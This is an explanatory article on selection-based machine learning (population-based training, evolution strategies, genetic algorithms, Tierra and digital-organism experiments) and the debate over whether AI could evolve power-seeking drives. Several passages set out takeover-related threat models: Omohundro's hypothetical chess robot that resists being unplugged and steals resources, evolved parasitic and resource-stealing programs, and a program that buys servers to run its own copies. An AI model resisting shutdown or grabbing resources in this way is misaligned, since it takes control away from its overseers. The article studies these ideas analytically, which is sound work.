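# Population-based training, league training and evolution strategies as selection processes in machine learning

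## The dispute over evolved drives, and what counts as natural selection

Most machine learning methods improve one model at a time, but some work on a population of agents, neural networks, prompts or programs. They score the members and copy or favour those that score well. In population-based training, many networks learn in parallel while altered copies of the strong ones replace the weak ones. In league training, learning agents play against one another and against frozen past versions of themselves. An evolution strategy tries random variants of a single set of parameters and moves that set by a score-weighted average of the variations. Related older systems include the digital organisms of the 1990s, which were short programs that copied themselves in a computer's memory. The newest include coding agents that rewrite their own code.

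The field's vocabulary, including "population", "generation", "mutation" and "fitness", comes from biology. Engineers can use these terms for convenience without asking how accurate the comparison is. But a common argument about the risks of AI depends on whether artificial systems have anything like an evolutionary history, and it is not obvious whether systems trained with these methods do.

### The objection and two replies

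In September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued against the fear that advanced AI would try to take power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, they defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and wrote that intelligence does not supply the goal. They argued that people tend to conflate intelligence with the urge to dominate because intelligence was key to social dominance and reproduction among our primate ancestors. In their view, AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and can serve whatever goals people give them.

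The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case in 2015. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes him as saying that "AI dystopias project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker argues that the confusion stems from our own origins, because natural selection is inherently competitive, and in the species it produced, reasoning comes with goals like dominating rivals and amassing resources. He added in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* that a designed system could just as easily think like the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, blobby altruists who barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

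Both sides agree on part of this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries about advanced AI, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which he opened by warning against reading human motives into machines. The dispute is over the claim that the human desire for power comes from natural selection and that machines, which have no such history, will lack it.

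Zador and LeCun's own examples complicate that claim. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Natural selection shaped both sexes by favoring whatever helped their ancestors reproduce. For males that included winning fights, but selection does not by itself produce a desire to dominate.

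One reply to the objection is that an agent can seek power without having evolved to. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It also has a reason to get more computing power and money for chess tutors, since both would help it win, and to steal them if nothing in its goal counts against theft. Bostrom calls the general claim instrumental convergence: some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, improve the odds of achieving a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He adds that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do it or that faces rivals of similar power. Gallow, in *Instrumental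 Divergence*, doubts the thesis itself. Using decision theory, he finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping its desires, but he sees no better than even odds that it would lean towards acquiring resources. The weight of the finding about resources depends on which choices his models include, because resources matter mainly for what an agent can do with them later.

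The other reply denies that machines lack an evolutionary history. Natural selection begins wherever certain minimal conditions hold, whether in cells or in silicon. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems competing in a market will meet those conditions. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, find his argument unconvincing as it stands. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have since warned that "evolvable AI" might be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence, according to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Population methods support this reply most strongly because their programs explicitly include a selection step, whereas it is open to interpretation whether a market selects among AI systems.

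### How a network learns, and where selection enters

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which fix the output it gives for each input. Training means changing those numbers, and the standard way of doing so is gradient descent. The designers choose a measure of error, the loss L. For every parameter at once, the training program works out how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L. Each parameter then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

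θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the full set of parameters, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step many thousands of times. The process doesn't require a population, because there is only one network and the slopes determine its next version without any contest among variants.

Reinforcement learning trains agents on tasks that have no list of correct answers. An agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that the designers' software computes, such as +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing. Training then uses the reward to adjust the agent's parameters, making actions that tended to precede high reward more likely. An agent can become very good at getting high reward without desiring it in any sense.

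Reinforcement learning is a little like selection, since the agent tries things and keeps what works. In his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes systems in which successful variants spread by reproducing from systems in which a central mechanism retains them. His example of the second kind is learning by trial and error, where something in the brain registers the good result and later generates similar behaviour, rather than the behaviour reproducing itself. Reinforcement learning in a single network belongs with trial and error. Nearly all reinforcement learning therefore involves selection in a loose sense, but only methods that copy whole members of a population involve it in the stricter sense.

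Such copying usually involves hyperparameters, the settings that gradient descent does not adjust, such as the learning rate η and the number of layers in the network. A simple way to choose them is to train several networks with different settings, compare the results and carry the best settings forward. The ordinary learning inside each network is the inner loop, and the slower process that selects among networks is the outer loop. When the two run together, both contribute to a strong final agent, and its score alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

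### Natural selection by degrees

The usual test for natural selection has three conditions, from the geneticist Richard Lewontin: members of a population differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential fitness).

The conditions are undemanding. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, notes that variation need not be random, though selection may explain less of the outcome if variation leans towards useful changes. The conditions also don't separate natural from artificial selection, a division he considers of no theoretical importance within biology, so a method isn't disqualified because a designer picks the winners. Reproduction does matter. If disease kills some members of a population and none of them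 breed, the mix of types changes, but Godfrey-Smith largely agrees with those who call this mere culling, which is only one part of natural selection. By the same standard, a laboratory that trains ten models and releases the best has only culled, and selection in the full sense starts when it copies the winner into another round.

For exact copying the arithmetic is short. Suppose a population has two types, A and B, that A makes up a fraction p of it, and that the two leave W_A and W_B copies per member on average. After one generation the fraction of A is

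p′ = p·W_A / (p·W_A + (1 − p)·W_B)

If A starts at one tenth of the population and leaves twice as many copies per member as B, it makes up more than half after four generations. This model, the replicator dynamics, assumes perfect copies and no mutation, and Godfrey-Smith's chapter treats it as an idealization for almost any real organism. It can be literally true of software, because a computer can copy a network's parameters exactly and replace every member of a fixed-size population at once.

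Some populations meet the three conditions but would not usually be called evolving. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* explains that the cells of a human body vary, pass on their features to daughter cells, and differ in ways that affect how well they persist and multiply. Yet few people would describe a healthy liver as an evolving population. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed treating the matter as one of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" whose axes are the properties that make selection powerful. Paradigmatic populations, which can build up complex new adaptations, score high on most of the axes, and marginal ones score low on some. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues' *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2011) is a review symposium on the book. In his part of it, Daniel Dennett describes what goes wrong at the low end of each of the main axes.

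Fidelity of copying is the most familiar of them. When it is low, copying errors destroy adaptations faster than selection can accumulate them. Digital copying is so exact that it produces almost no variation, and a method that never alters its copies will stall once the best original has taken over. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal because they multiply at different rates but do not mutate. Designers of population methods therefore have to add the mutations themselves.

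Another axis is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every possible design. When the landscape is smooth, small changes in design make small changes in fitness, so a population can improve in small steps. A population on a rugged landscape gets stuck because there is no path of gradual improvement. Network parameters tend to give a smooth landscape, because slightly changing all of them usually changes behaviour slightly. The landscape for ordinary program code is much less smooth, since one wrong character can stop a program from running.

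The remaining axis that matters here is how far success depends on a member's intrinsic features. When success depends on circumstance instead, chance determines which members are copied, and the population drifts. Body cells score low on this axis because whether a cell's descendants reach the next human generation depends far more on whether it is in the germ line than on its intrinsic features. Similarly, in machine learning, copying a network that came out ahead because it met weak opponents or had a lucky run of test games spreads nothing of value.

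### Three things called acquisitive

Acquisitive behaviour means gathering or holding resources, territory or influence. It can have quite different causes, and the dispute over AI risk is hard to follow without distinguishing them.

The simplest cause of an agent's behaviour is reward. If a game gives a point for every apple, a trained agent will collect apples because of the scoring rule, and changing the rule would change the behaviour.

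An agent may also gather resources as a means to another goal. In a strategy game where only victory earns reward, good players still mine minerals because they need them to build armies. Omohundro's chess robot would likewise seek money as a means to its goal. Such gathering should stop once the agent can tell that the resource no longer helps.

A drive is a persistent disposition to seek something across situations, even when the current task neither rewards nor benefits from seeking it. Human hunger and ambition are examples. Omohundro instead uses "drives" for subgoals that agents adopt as means to their other goals. Bostrom objected to this usage, remarking that nobody would say people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, although doing so serves the goals of nearly everyone in a modern society.

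Pinker, Zador and LeCun are mostly talking about drives, while instrumental convergence is about means. Both sides could be right, because a machine with no drive for power might still gather a great deal of it while pursuing another goal. Only the selection reply directly addresses their objection, because it predicts drives.

To tell which cause is at work, one has to remove the reward or make the resource useless and see whether the agent keeps taking it. Counting how much it takes is not enough. Even if it does continue, selection may not be the cause. An agent that was rewarded for gathering in thousands of varied settings during gradient learning could well keep gathering in a new setting where it earns no reward, and this would count as a drive even though selection had no part in it.

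### Five questions for any case

How closely a given method resembles natural selection, and whether the resemblance has any bearing on acquisitiveness, comes down to five questions.

1. What does the method copy? It may be a whole network, a few hyperparameters, a prompt or a program. A chain of copies, each inheriting from the one before, is a lineage, and selection can build up complex traits only along lineages that last. Where designers move good ideas freely from one lineage to another, Boudry and Friederich argue, natural selection loses traction.

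2. Where does variation come from? At one end is blind noise. At the other is a source that already has some grasp of the problem, such as an engineer or a language model proposing edits. The better the proposals, the less of the final design selection has to account for.

3. Who sets fitness? Usually the designers do, through a measure such as win rate or a benchmark score; this is human-set fitness. Fitness is emergent when nobody specifies it and it consists only in surviving and being copied in some environment. Biology may not care about the difference, but a forecast of behaviour has to. Human-set fitness favours grabbing only where grabbing raises the score, while under emergent fitness anything that yields more copies will spread.

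4. How much of the result does selection explain, compared with gradient learning? The Price equation, a piece of bookkeeping from evolutionary theory that Godfrey-Smith's chapter sets out, gives a way to split the credit: ΔZ̄ = Cov(Z, W) + E_W(ΔZ). Z is any measurable trait, and W is a member's number of descendants relative to the average. The covariance is the part due to some members leaving more descendants than others; the last term is the average change between ancestors and the descendants they are linked to, weighted by W. Take four networks that score 10, 20, 30 and 40. The program replaces the worst with a copy of the best, which lifts the average from 25 to 32.5, and a round of gradient training then adds 10 points to each. Selection contributed 7.5 of the 17.5 points gained. The split holds for that round only. If the copied network also carried a better learning rate, selection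 has quietly speeded up the learning in every later round, and the equation will enter those gains under learning. A control run with the copying switched off is better evidence, where researchers have done one.

5. Can a member affect its own copying, other than by doing the task well? It might do so by changing which opponents or users it meets, by interfering with the scoring, or by seizing the memory or computing time that copies need. When an outside program does all the copying on the strength of a score that members cannot touch, hoarding brings a member no extra copies unless it also lifts the score. When members copy themselves and compete for the space to do it, taking space and reproducing are nearly the same act.

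## Tierra and its successors: digital organisms judged only by survival

In the early 1990s Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"), a computer world in which programs evolved without a task or a score. The programs copied themselves, and some left more copies than others. Tierra therefore shows what selection does in a computer when fitness emerges entirely from how many copies programs leave.

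### How Tierra works

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) treats processor time as energy and memory as living space. The memory, which Ray called the soup, held 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with a single handwritten program, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself.

The ancestor first searches for the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then requests a free block of that size from the operating system, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and releases the copy, which gets its own virtual processor. The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813.

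The operating system gives each program a small slice of processor time in turn. A program can write only to its own memory and the block reserved for its offspring, but it can read and run any program's code. Mutations are random bit flips. About one occurs for every 10,000 instructions executed, and copying adds about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When the soup is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. Newborn programs join at the bottom, and programs that make errors move up, so older and faulty programs tend to be removed first.

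Tierra fully meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Its programs don't learn during their lifetimes, so no inner learning loop contributes to their adaptation alongside selection.

### Parasites and their enemies

The ancestor and its offspring fill the soup after about 400,000 executed instructions, when there are about 375 programs. After that, a program has to die before another can be born. Shorter programs have an advantage because they have less to copy. According to the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger, the shortest self-copier to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

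A program can also be shorter if it has no copying code. The ancestor marks the start of its copying code with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110, so flipping one bit turns the first marker into the second. A mutant with that flip measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring that lack the copying code. These offspring can't reproduce alone. When one calls for the pattern 1100, which it lacks, the search continues into neighbouring memory, usually for 200 to 400 instructions in each direction. If there is a complete program within that range, the offspring runs that program's copying code and reproduces. Ray called these programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

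A parasite does not directly harm its host, but it competes for space and reproduces faster. As hosts become scarce, more of the parasites' searches fail, the errors push the parasites up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. With mutation switched off, Ray saw the two populations rise and fall in cycles, as predators and prey do.

With mutation on, the hosts changed too. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions then got around the resistance. Other hosts, called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. They had 80 instructions, 19 of which differed from the ancestor's. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, control passes into the hyper-parasite's reproductive loop and never returns to the parasite. The loop replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the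 parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on.

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, leaving communities of closely related programs. Programs of 61 instructions evolved in these communities and could reproduce only beside similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Cheaters of 27 instructions then invaded by sitting between two of these programs and capturing control as it passed.

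### Taking without a goal

These programs literally took resources. Parasites occupied memory that other programs could have used, and hyper-parasites captured processor time that the system had allotted to parasites. But nothing in a parasite's 45 instructions could serve as a goal or a model of the world. The parasite runs the same search for a matching pattern even when no host is within reach, and is more likely to die as a result. "Acquisitive behaviour" describes this more accurately than "drive" because the parasite has only a single move, though its persistence is a little like a drive.

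Emergent fitness still depends on rules that somebody wrote, in this case Ray. His ancestor program already claimed memory and multiplied until the soup was full, so evolution did not have to discover how to take up space. It did discover how to exploit other programs, for which Ray had provided no instruction, although he had allowed programs to run one another's code. His settings also mattered. If every program gets the same slice of time, small programs get more time per instruction, and the communities whose ecology he studied in detail all evolved under selection for small size.

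### Replicators that nobody wrote

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) later started without a handwritten ancestor. They filled a soup with 131,072 programs, each 64 random bytes long, using a stripped-down language where only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, or epoch, the system joins random pairs end to end, runs each pair as one program for a limited number of steps, and splits it again. Programs can rewrite themselves and their partners. The system never adds or removes programs, so a program can multiply only by overwriting another.

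In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. Takeovers were about as frequent with random mutation switched off. Only three in 1,000 runs of 128 epochs had a takeover, so the random starting programs seldom contained a successful replicator. The team concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

Two members of that team have since helped to revise the conclusion. The original experiments detected replicators only once they had taken over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a test that recognises a single replicator. In the interacting soup, they found the first one after testing an average of about 5 million programs. Random drawing took about 29 million programs when bytes were uniformly distributed, but only about 450,000 when each byte had an even chance of being a working instruction.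 Interaction was therefore not an especially good way of finding replicators. Chance can produce the first one, and selection then takes over, but replicators can spread only by interacting with other programs and overwriting them.

Replicators don't arise in every language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw one emerge in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where the shortest replicator they could write by hand was 60 bytes long. A variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator also produced none from a random start, though handwritten replicators often took over quickly once added.

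*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) added an instruction called STEAL to test whether evolution in such soups favours taking as much energy as possible. The experiment used 16,384 random programs of 32 bytes in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. Every program receives 24 units of energy per epoch and uses one unit per instruction, and in each pair the program with more energy runs faster. STEAL takes energy from the partner, but a fifth of it is lost in the transfer.

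Suppose that copying takes 11 instructions and a thief removes 16 units. The net change in a program's energy is then:

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program gains more in the short run by stealing energy, whatever its partner does, but two thieves end up with less than two programs that don't steal. Standard models predict that stealing will prevail when partners meet at random and remember nothing. Instead, it fell to low levels in every configuration the team tried. Their explanation is that thieves slow down the shared computation and may run out of energy before they finish copying themselves, while other programs build up reserves, run faster and can overwrite a thief while it is still working.

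When the team varied the amount stolen, thieves still made up between about 8% and 31% of the population on average. The team left out the case in which stealing wastes nothing, where they would expect plain competition. Selection limited theft because it interfered with copying, but the programs that the team calls cooperative still reproduce by overwriting others, so "cooperation does not mean harmlessness in general".

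### Neural agents without rewards or resets

Results from programs this short don't show whether the same thing happens in agents that perceive and move. Neuroevolution, which changes neural networks by mutation and selection instead of gradient descent, usually proceeds in episodes: agents perform a task, the best ones reproduce, and the world resets. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) removed both the task score and the resets. Its world was a grid of 400 by 200 cells that ran for a million steps with up to 1,000 agents, each with a network of 2,445 parameters. An agent that kept its energy high enough for 140 steps produced a mutated copy, and one whose energy stayed too low for 200 steps died. Food grew mainly next to other food, so agents that ate a patch bare also removed most of its future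 food, and no reset restored it.

Three of the five runs collapsed. In the run the team analysed most closely, two foraging strategies came to coexist. Some agents travelled in straight lines and ate whatever they met, while others stayed beside a patch of food and let it spread. The team then tested 50 of the evolved agents, one at a time, in small worlds. Nine ate less readily where food was plentiful than where it was scarce.

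Food did not regrow in the test worlds, so those nine no longer gained anything by waiting. They still held back, although with such small networks and short tests they may have had no way to notice the change. In this case, selection for survival produced something like a drive to hold back, but a conditional one. When the team let the agents reproduce, so that newcomers appeared, consumption rose for a while before the group slowed again.

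Both altruism and killing evolved in related experiments. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) let up to 2,500 agents hand food to a neighbour. Parents evolved to feed their own offspring, and did so more in worlds where the young struggled to survive alone. The parent loses energy by feeding, but its offspring carries a nearly identical network, so the behaviour can spread by helping copies of that network survive.

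Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at Harvard, worked on a much larger scale in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Their worlds had up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells and more than 60,000 agents, whose networks had roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters. An agent must collect biomass to reproduce, and the world contains a fixed total, so whatever one agent carries is unavailable to the rest. In a world with a beach, agents with a compass evolved to walk inland, gather biomass left by dead agents, and return to the water they needed. This happened in all four runs at every world size from 256 by 256 cells upwards. In an ocean world, agents that could see attacked rarely, but about 75% of their attacks killed the target, which then dropped what it was carrying. The designers supplied the "attack" and "eat" actions, and evolution determined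 when agents used them.

### From survival to a task score

These systems show that selection for persistence can produce resource-taking, even in things with no intelligence. Part of that result is close to a tautology, because making a copy in each of these worlds requires some of the contested resource. A Tierran program needs a block of memory and the processor time to fill it, and a grid agent needs energy or biomass. Lineages that obtained none would not have survived to be observed. It is more informative that selection also favoured taking from others, in Tierra by routes nobody had planned. Even that depended on how much a lineage lost by taking, since in other worlds the winning lineages left energy alone or gave food away.

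None of this carries over directly to selection by task score, where an outside program does the copying, and hoarding helps only if it raises the score. Copying high scorers is closer to breeding than to an ecosystem like Tierra. Avida, a similar system whose organisms in one experiment behaved differently when tested, lies in between because it gives extra processor time to organisms that perform certain computations.

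Tierra therefore supports only a narrow case against Pinker, Zador and LeCun. It shows that a machine can have an evolutionary history, but we can infer little from it about an engineered system unless copying in that system also depends on what its members manage to take.

### Small worlds, plateaus and confinement

Even emergent fitness calls for caution, because the simulated worlds are tiny and their populations often die out. Bejjani and colleagues found that extinction was more likely in smaller worlds and that some behaviours appeared reliably only in larger ones. Results can also differ from run to run. In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) let up to 10,000 neural cells compete on a grid, using reinforcement learning as well as evolution in some conditions. They did only three training runs per condition, and the winner of their six-way contests depended on which saved networks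 were used and on the setting. One run out of five, in the work of Hamon and colleagues, is weak evidence for how often restraint evolves.

Evolution in these systems also tends to level off. In Ray's longest runs, which favoured neither small nor large programs, program lengths stayed in the 80s for 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions. They then jumped to about 400 to 800 within one or two million instructions, and the communities did not later settle at substantially greater lengths. Two communities died out, probably because their programs had grown too long to copy accurately at the prevailing mutation rate. Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, likewise removed the fitness measure from a simulated chemical world and found that evolution continued but hit a "hard phenotypic complexity ceiling". Agents that altered their surroundings did not break it,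 but a different genome encoding gave the first signs of further growth.

All these organisms live inside a simulation. Ray confined Tierra to a virtual computer partly for safety, since evolving machine code might turn into viruses that are hard to eradicate, whereas a Tierran program is only data to the real machine. He also doubted that real machine languages could support much evolution, because almost any mutation breaks a program. The Z80 experiments weaken that second reason. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw successive generations of replicators displace one another in the Z80's instruction set, although their emulator kept faulty programs from reaching outside their own small memory. Programs can now copy themselves outside a simulation too. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a program that pays in Bitcoin for the commercial servers that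 run its copies.

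## Evolution strategies: estimating a gradient from random variants

In the evolution strategies (ES) that machine-learning researchers mostly use today, the training program scores each variant and then deletes it, so the variants leave no copies, unlike programs in Tierra, which persisted only through their copies. Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI revived interest in the method with *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which they trained networks to play Atari video games and control simulated robots. They describe ES in terms of generations, mutation and fitness, but its central calculation estimates a gradient. Some researchers therefore regard ES as gradient descent under a biological name.

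### The algorithm

The method keeps one set of parameters, θ, and repeats four steps.

1. The program draws n lists of random numbers, ε₁ to εₙ. Each list has one number per parameter, and the numbers follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. It builds n variants, θ + σε₁, θ + σε₂ and so on. The setting σ fixes the size of the perturbations.
3. It runs each variant on the task, for instance through a whole game, and records the score F.
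4. It moves θ by a score-weighted average of the perturbations and discards every variant:

θ_new = θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here α is the learning rate. Perturbations with higher scores get more weight in the sum. In practice, the program first converts the scores to ranks so that one extreme score cannot dominate.

ES is appealing in practice because the computers have to exchange little data. Each machine can regenerate the others' perturbations from shared random seeds, so it only has to send its score, a single number. With 1,440 processor cores, Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes, compared with about 11 hours on one 18-core machine. On 51 Atari games, ES did better than A3C, a standard gradient-based method of reinforcement learning, on 23 and worse on 28. It needed about the same amount of computation but three times as much gameplay.

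### Why the average points uphill

A game score can jump suddenly when a parameter changes slightly, so it may have no usable slope. ES climbs a smoothed version of the score instead, which is the average over the whole cloud of variants around θ:

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

E stands for the average over all possible draws of ε. To find the slope of J, write z = θ + σε for a variant's parameters and p(z) for the density of variants at z. Then J(θ) = ∫ F(z) p(z) dz. Moving θ shifts the cloud but does not change the score at any fixed point z, so only p depends on θ. For a Gaussian cloud, p(z) is proportional to exp(−|z − θ|²/2σ²), and differentiating with respect to θ gives

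∇p = p · (z − θ)/σ² = p · ε/σ

Substituting this into the integral gives the result:

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) ε]

The right-hand side contains scores and perturbations but no derivative of F. Step 4 of the algorithm uses the same formula, with n samples in place of the full average.

An example with a single parameter shows the formula at work. Let F(θ) = −(θ − 3)², which peaks at 3, and start at θ = 0 with σ = 0.1. The perturbations ε = +1 and ε = −1 produce variants at 0.1 and −0.1, which score −8.41 and −9.61. The estimate is

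(1/0.1) × [(−8.41)(+1) + (−9.61)(−1)] / 2 = 10 × 0.6 = 6

The true slope of F at 0 is −2(0 − 3), which is also 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ moves to 0.6, well beyond either variant. But if the program had drawn only ε = +1, the estimate would have been −84.1, which points the wrong way. The formula is right only on average, so Salimans and colleagues use many perturbations and test them in mirrored pairs like the one above.

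### A genetic algorithm keeps its winners

A genetic algorithm would instead keep the better of these two variants, the one at 0.1, as a parent and mutate it to produce the next generation.

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) describes a deliberately simple genetic algorithm tested at Uber AI Labs. Each generation had about 1,000 networks with more than four million parameters each. The top scorers became parents, and each child was a copy of one randomly chosen parent with Gaussian noise added to its parameters. The best network also passed into the next generation unchanged, a rule called elitism. On 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm, ES and DQN (another gradient-based method) each had the best score on three, and A3C had the best score on four.

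In this algorithm, a network can be stored as its lineage. The team saved each one as the random seed of its first ancestor followed by the seed of every mutation since, which takes up only a few thousand bytes. Rebuilding an ES network from seeds would require the seed and score of every variant from every round, because all of them affected the result.

On two of the games, Skiing and Venture, though, the typical run passed DQN's final score within one generation, too soon for inheritance to matter much. Culling a thousand nearly random networks down to the best one was enough.

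### Natural selection also climbs gradients

Such and colleagues call ES gradient-based and their own algorithm gradient-free. The standard equations for natural selection don't support the further argument that ES follows a gradient, natural selection does not, and ES is therefore not Darwinian.

Start with the Price equation, ΔZ̄ = Cov(Z, W) + E_W(ΔZ), where the covariance is the part due to selection. Let the trait Z be a variant's parameters, θ + σε. Suppose that all scores are positive and that each variant leaves exact copies in proportion to its score. Its relative fitness W is then F/J, because J is the average score. The second term is zero, since copying changes nothing. The first follows from the gradient formula. The perturbations average zero, so

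Cov(Z, F) = σ E[Fε] = σ² ∇J

Dividing by J gives

Cov(Z, W) = σ² ∇J / J = σ² ∇ln J

On average, the ES step points in the same direction as the change that selection would make in this imaginary population. The two differ only in length, which the learning rate sets for ES. In the example above, adding 20 to both scores makes them positive, at 11.59 and 10.39. If the two variants reproduced in those proportions, the population's average would move from 0 to about 0.0055. ES moved much further in the same direction, from 0 to 0.6.

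In the 1970s the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande derived a very similar equation for organisms:

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of average traits in a population, W̄ is its average fitness, and G is a matrix of how much heritable variation each trait has and how the traits vary together. Under Lande's assumptions, which include normally distributed traits, selection moves a population up the slope of log average fitness. ES is the special case in which G is σ² times the identity matrix, so every parameter varies equally and independently. In real organisms, traits vary unequally and together, so selection often moves a population at an angle to the steepest route. Selection can also use up the variation, whereas an ES program renews it every round.

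In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved a related result for a method that keeps the mutants it accepts. Each step adds a small Gaussian mutation, with standard deviation σ, to all the parameters of a single network. The mutant replaces the original with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)), where ΔU is the increase in the loss and β sets how strictly the method rejects worse mutants. The method always accepts improvements and sometimes accepts mutants that do worse. As the mutations become very small, the parameters follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. If the method rejects every mutant that does worse, the parameters still move down the gradient on average, but at a speed that does not depend on its steepness.

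The proof covers a single network, not a population, and Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, including mutations that rewire the network, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. But each accepted mutant inherits from the network it replaces, which produces a lineage shaped by blind mutation and a test of merit. This lineage also follows the gradient on average, so following a gradient can't be what separates ES from natural selection.

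### What separates ES from evolution

ES is more Darwinian in two respects than many methods that fit the term better overall. Its variation is blind, and its variants don't learn individually, so all the improvement comes from comparing them. In population-based training, by contrast, the networks also learn by gradient descent between rounds of copying.

ES has no lineages. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) calls the variants "pseudo-offspring" because the program merges them all back into a single point, whereas nothing in nature mates hundreds or thousands of individuals at once. θ could be compared to the average of a gene pool to which every variant contributes, except that in versions that subtract the average score, such as those using ranks or standardised scores, a below-average variant contributes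 its mutation in reverse. No organism passes on the opposite of its genes. Two rival designs also cannot survive side by side from one round to the next in ES, whereas Tierra's hosts and parasites did.

The other difference is that people set the fitness measure. If seizing extra memory raised a variant's score, θ would move towards seizing memory, but ordinary reinforcement learning would reward the same behaviour. People also set the fitness measure in the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues, which has proper lineages, because its networks become parents only through their game scores. Who sets the fitness measure therefore matters more for predicting acquisitive behaviour than whether lineages exist. Neither method gives much reason to expect a drive for resources beyond what the score rewards.

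### Where ES departs from a plain gradient

ES still differs from gradient descent, partly because its gradient estimates are noisier. Zhang and colleagues measured this noise on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, because they could compute the true gradient there and compare it with the estimate. Their network had about 3.3 million parameters. With 10,000 variants per step, the correlation between the estimated and true gradients was 3.9%. True gradients from two different random batches of images had a correlation of 39%, so gradient descent on batches also follows imperfect directions.

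Even with this poor estimate, the ES network classified 96.99% of the test images correctly after 2,000 steps, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent. The team predicted that a correlation of 20% would roughly match gradient descent, and reaching it took about 274,000 variants. When they added the right amount of random noise to true gradients, the learning curve was almost identical to that of ES, including small fluctuations. With perturbations this small (σ = 0.002), ES was in effect gradient descent with a lot of noise.

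With larger perturbations, ES behaves differently from gradient descent no matter how many variants it averages over, because ES climbs J, the average score of the cloud, whereas gradient descent climbs the score at its centre. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with simple two-parameter landscapes. One is a donut, with a ring of high scores around a hole where the score is zero. With σ at 0.16, ES settles with θ in the middle of the hole, because most of the variants land on the ring. With σ at 0.002, it stops at the edge of the hole, as gradient descent does. On another landscape, a wide cloud crosses a gap with no slope because some of its variants land on the far side. But a wide cloud also fails to follow a narrowing path to the highest scores, because too many variants fall off.

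The same preference appeared in a realistic task, making a simulated humanoid walk. The team took ten networks from each of three methods, all trained to walk about equally well, and perturbed each network 1,000 times. Networks from ES kept significantly more of their performance than those from the genetic algorithm or from TRPO, a gradient-based method. The genetic algorithm's networks did worse even with the much smaller perturbations used during their own evolution.

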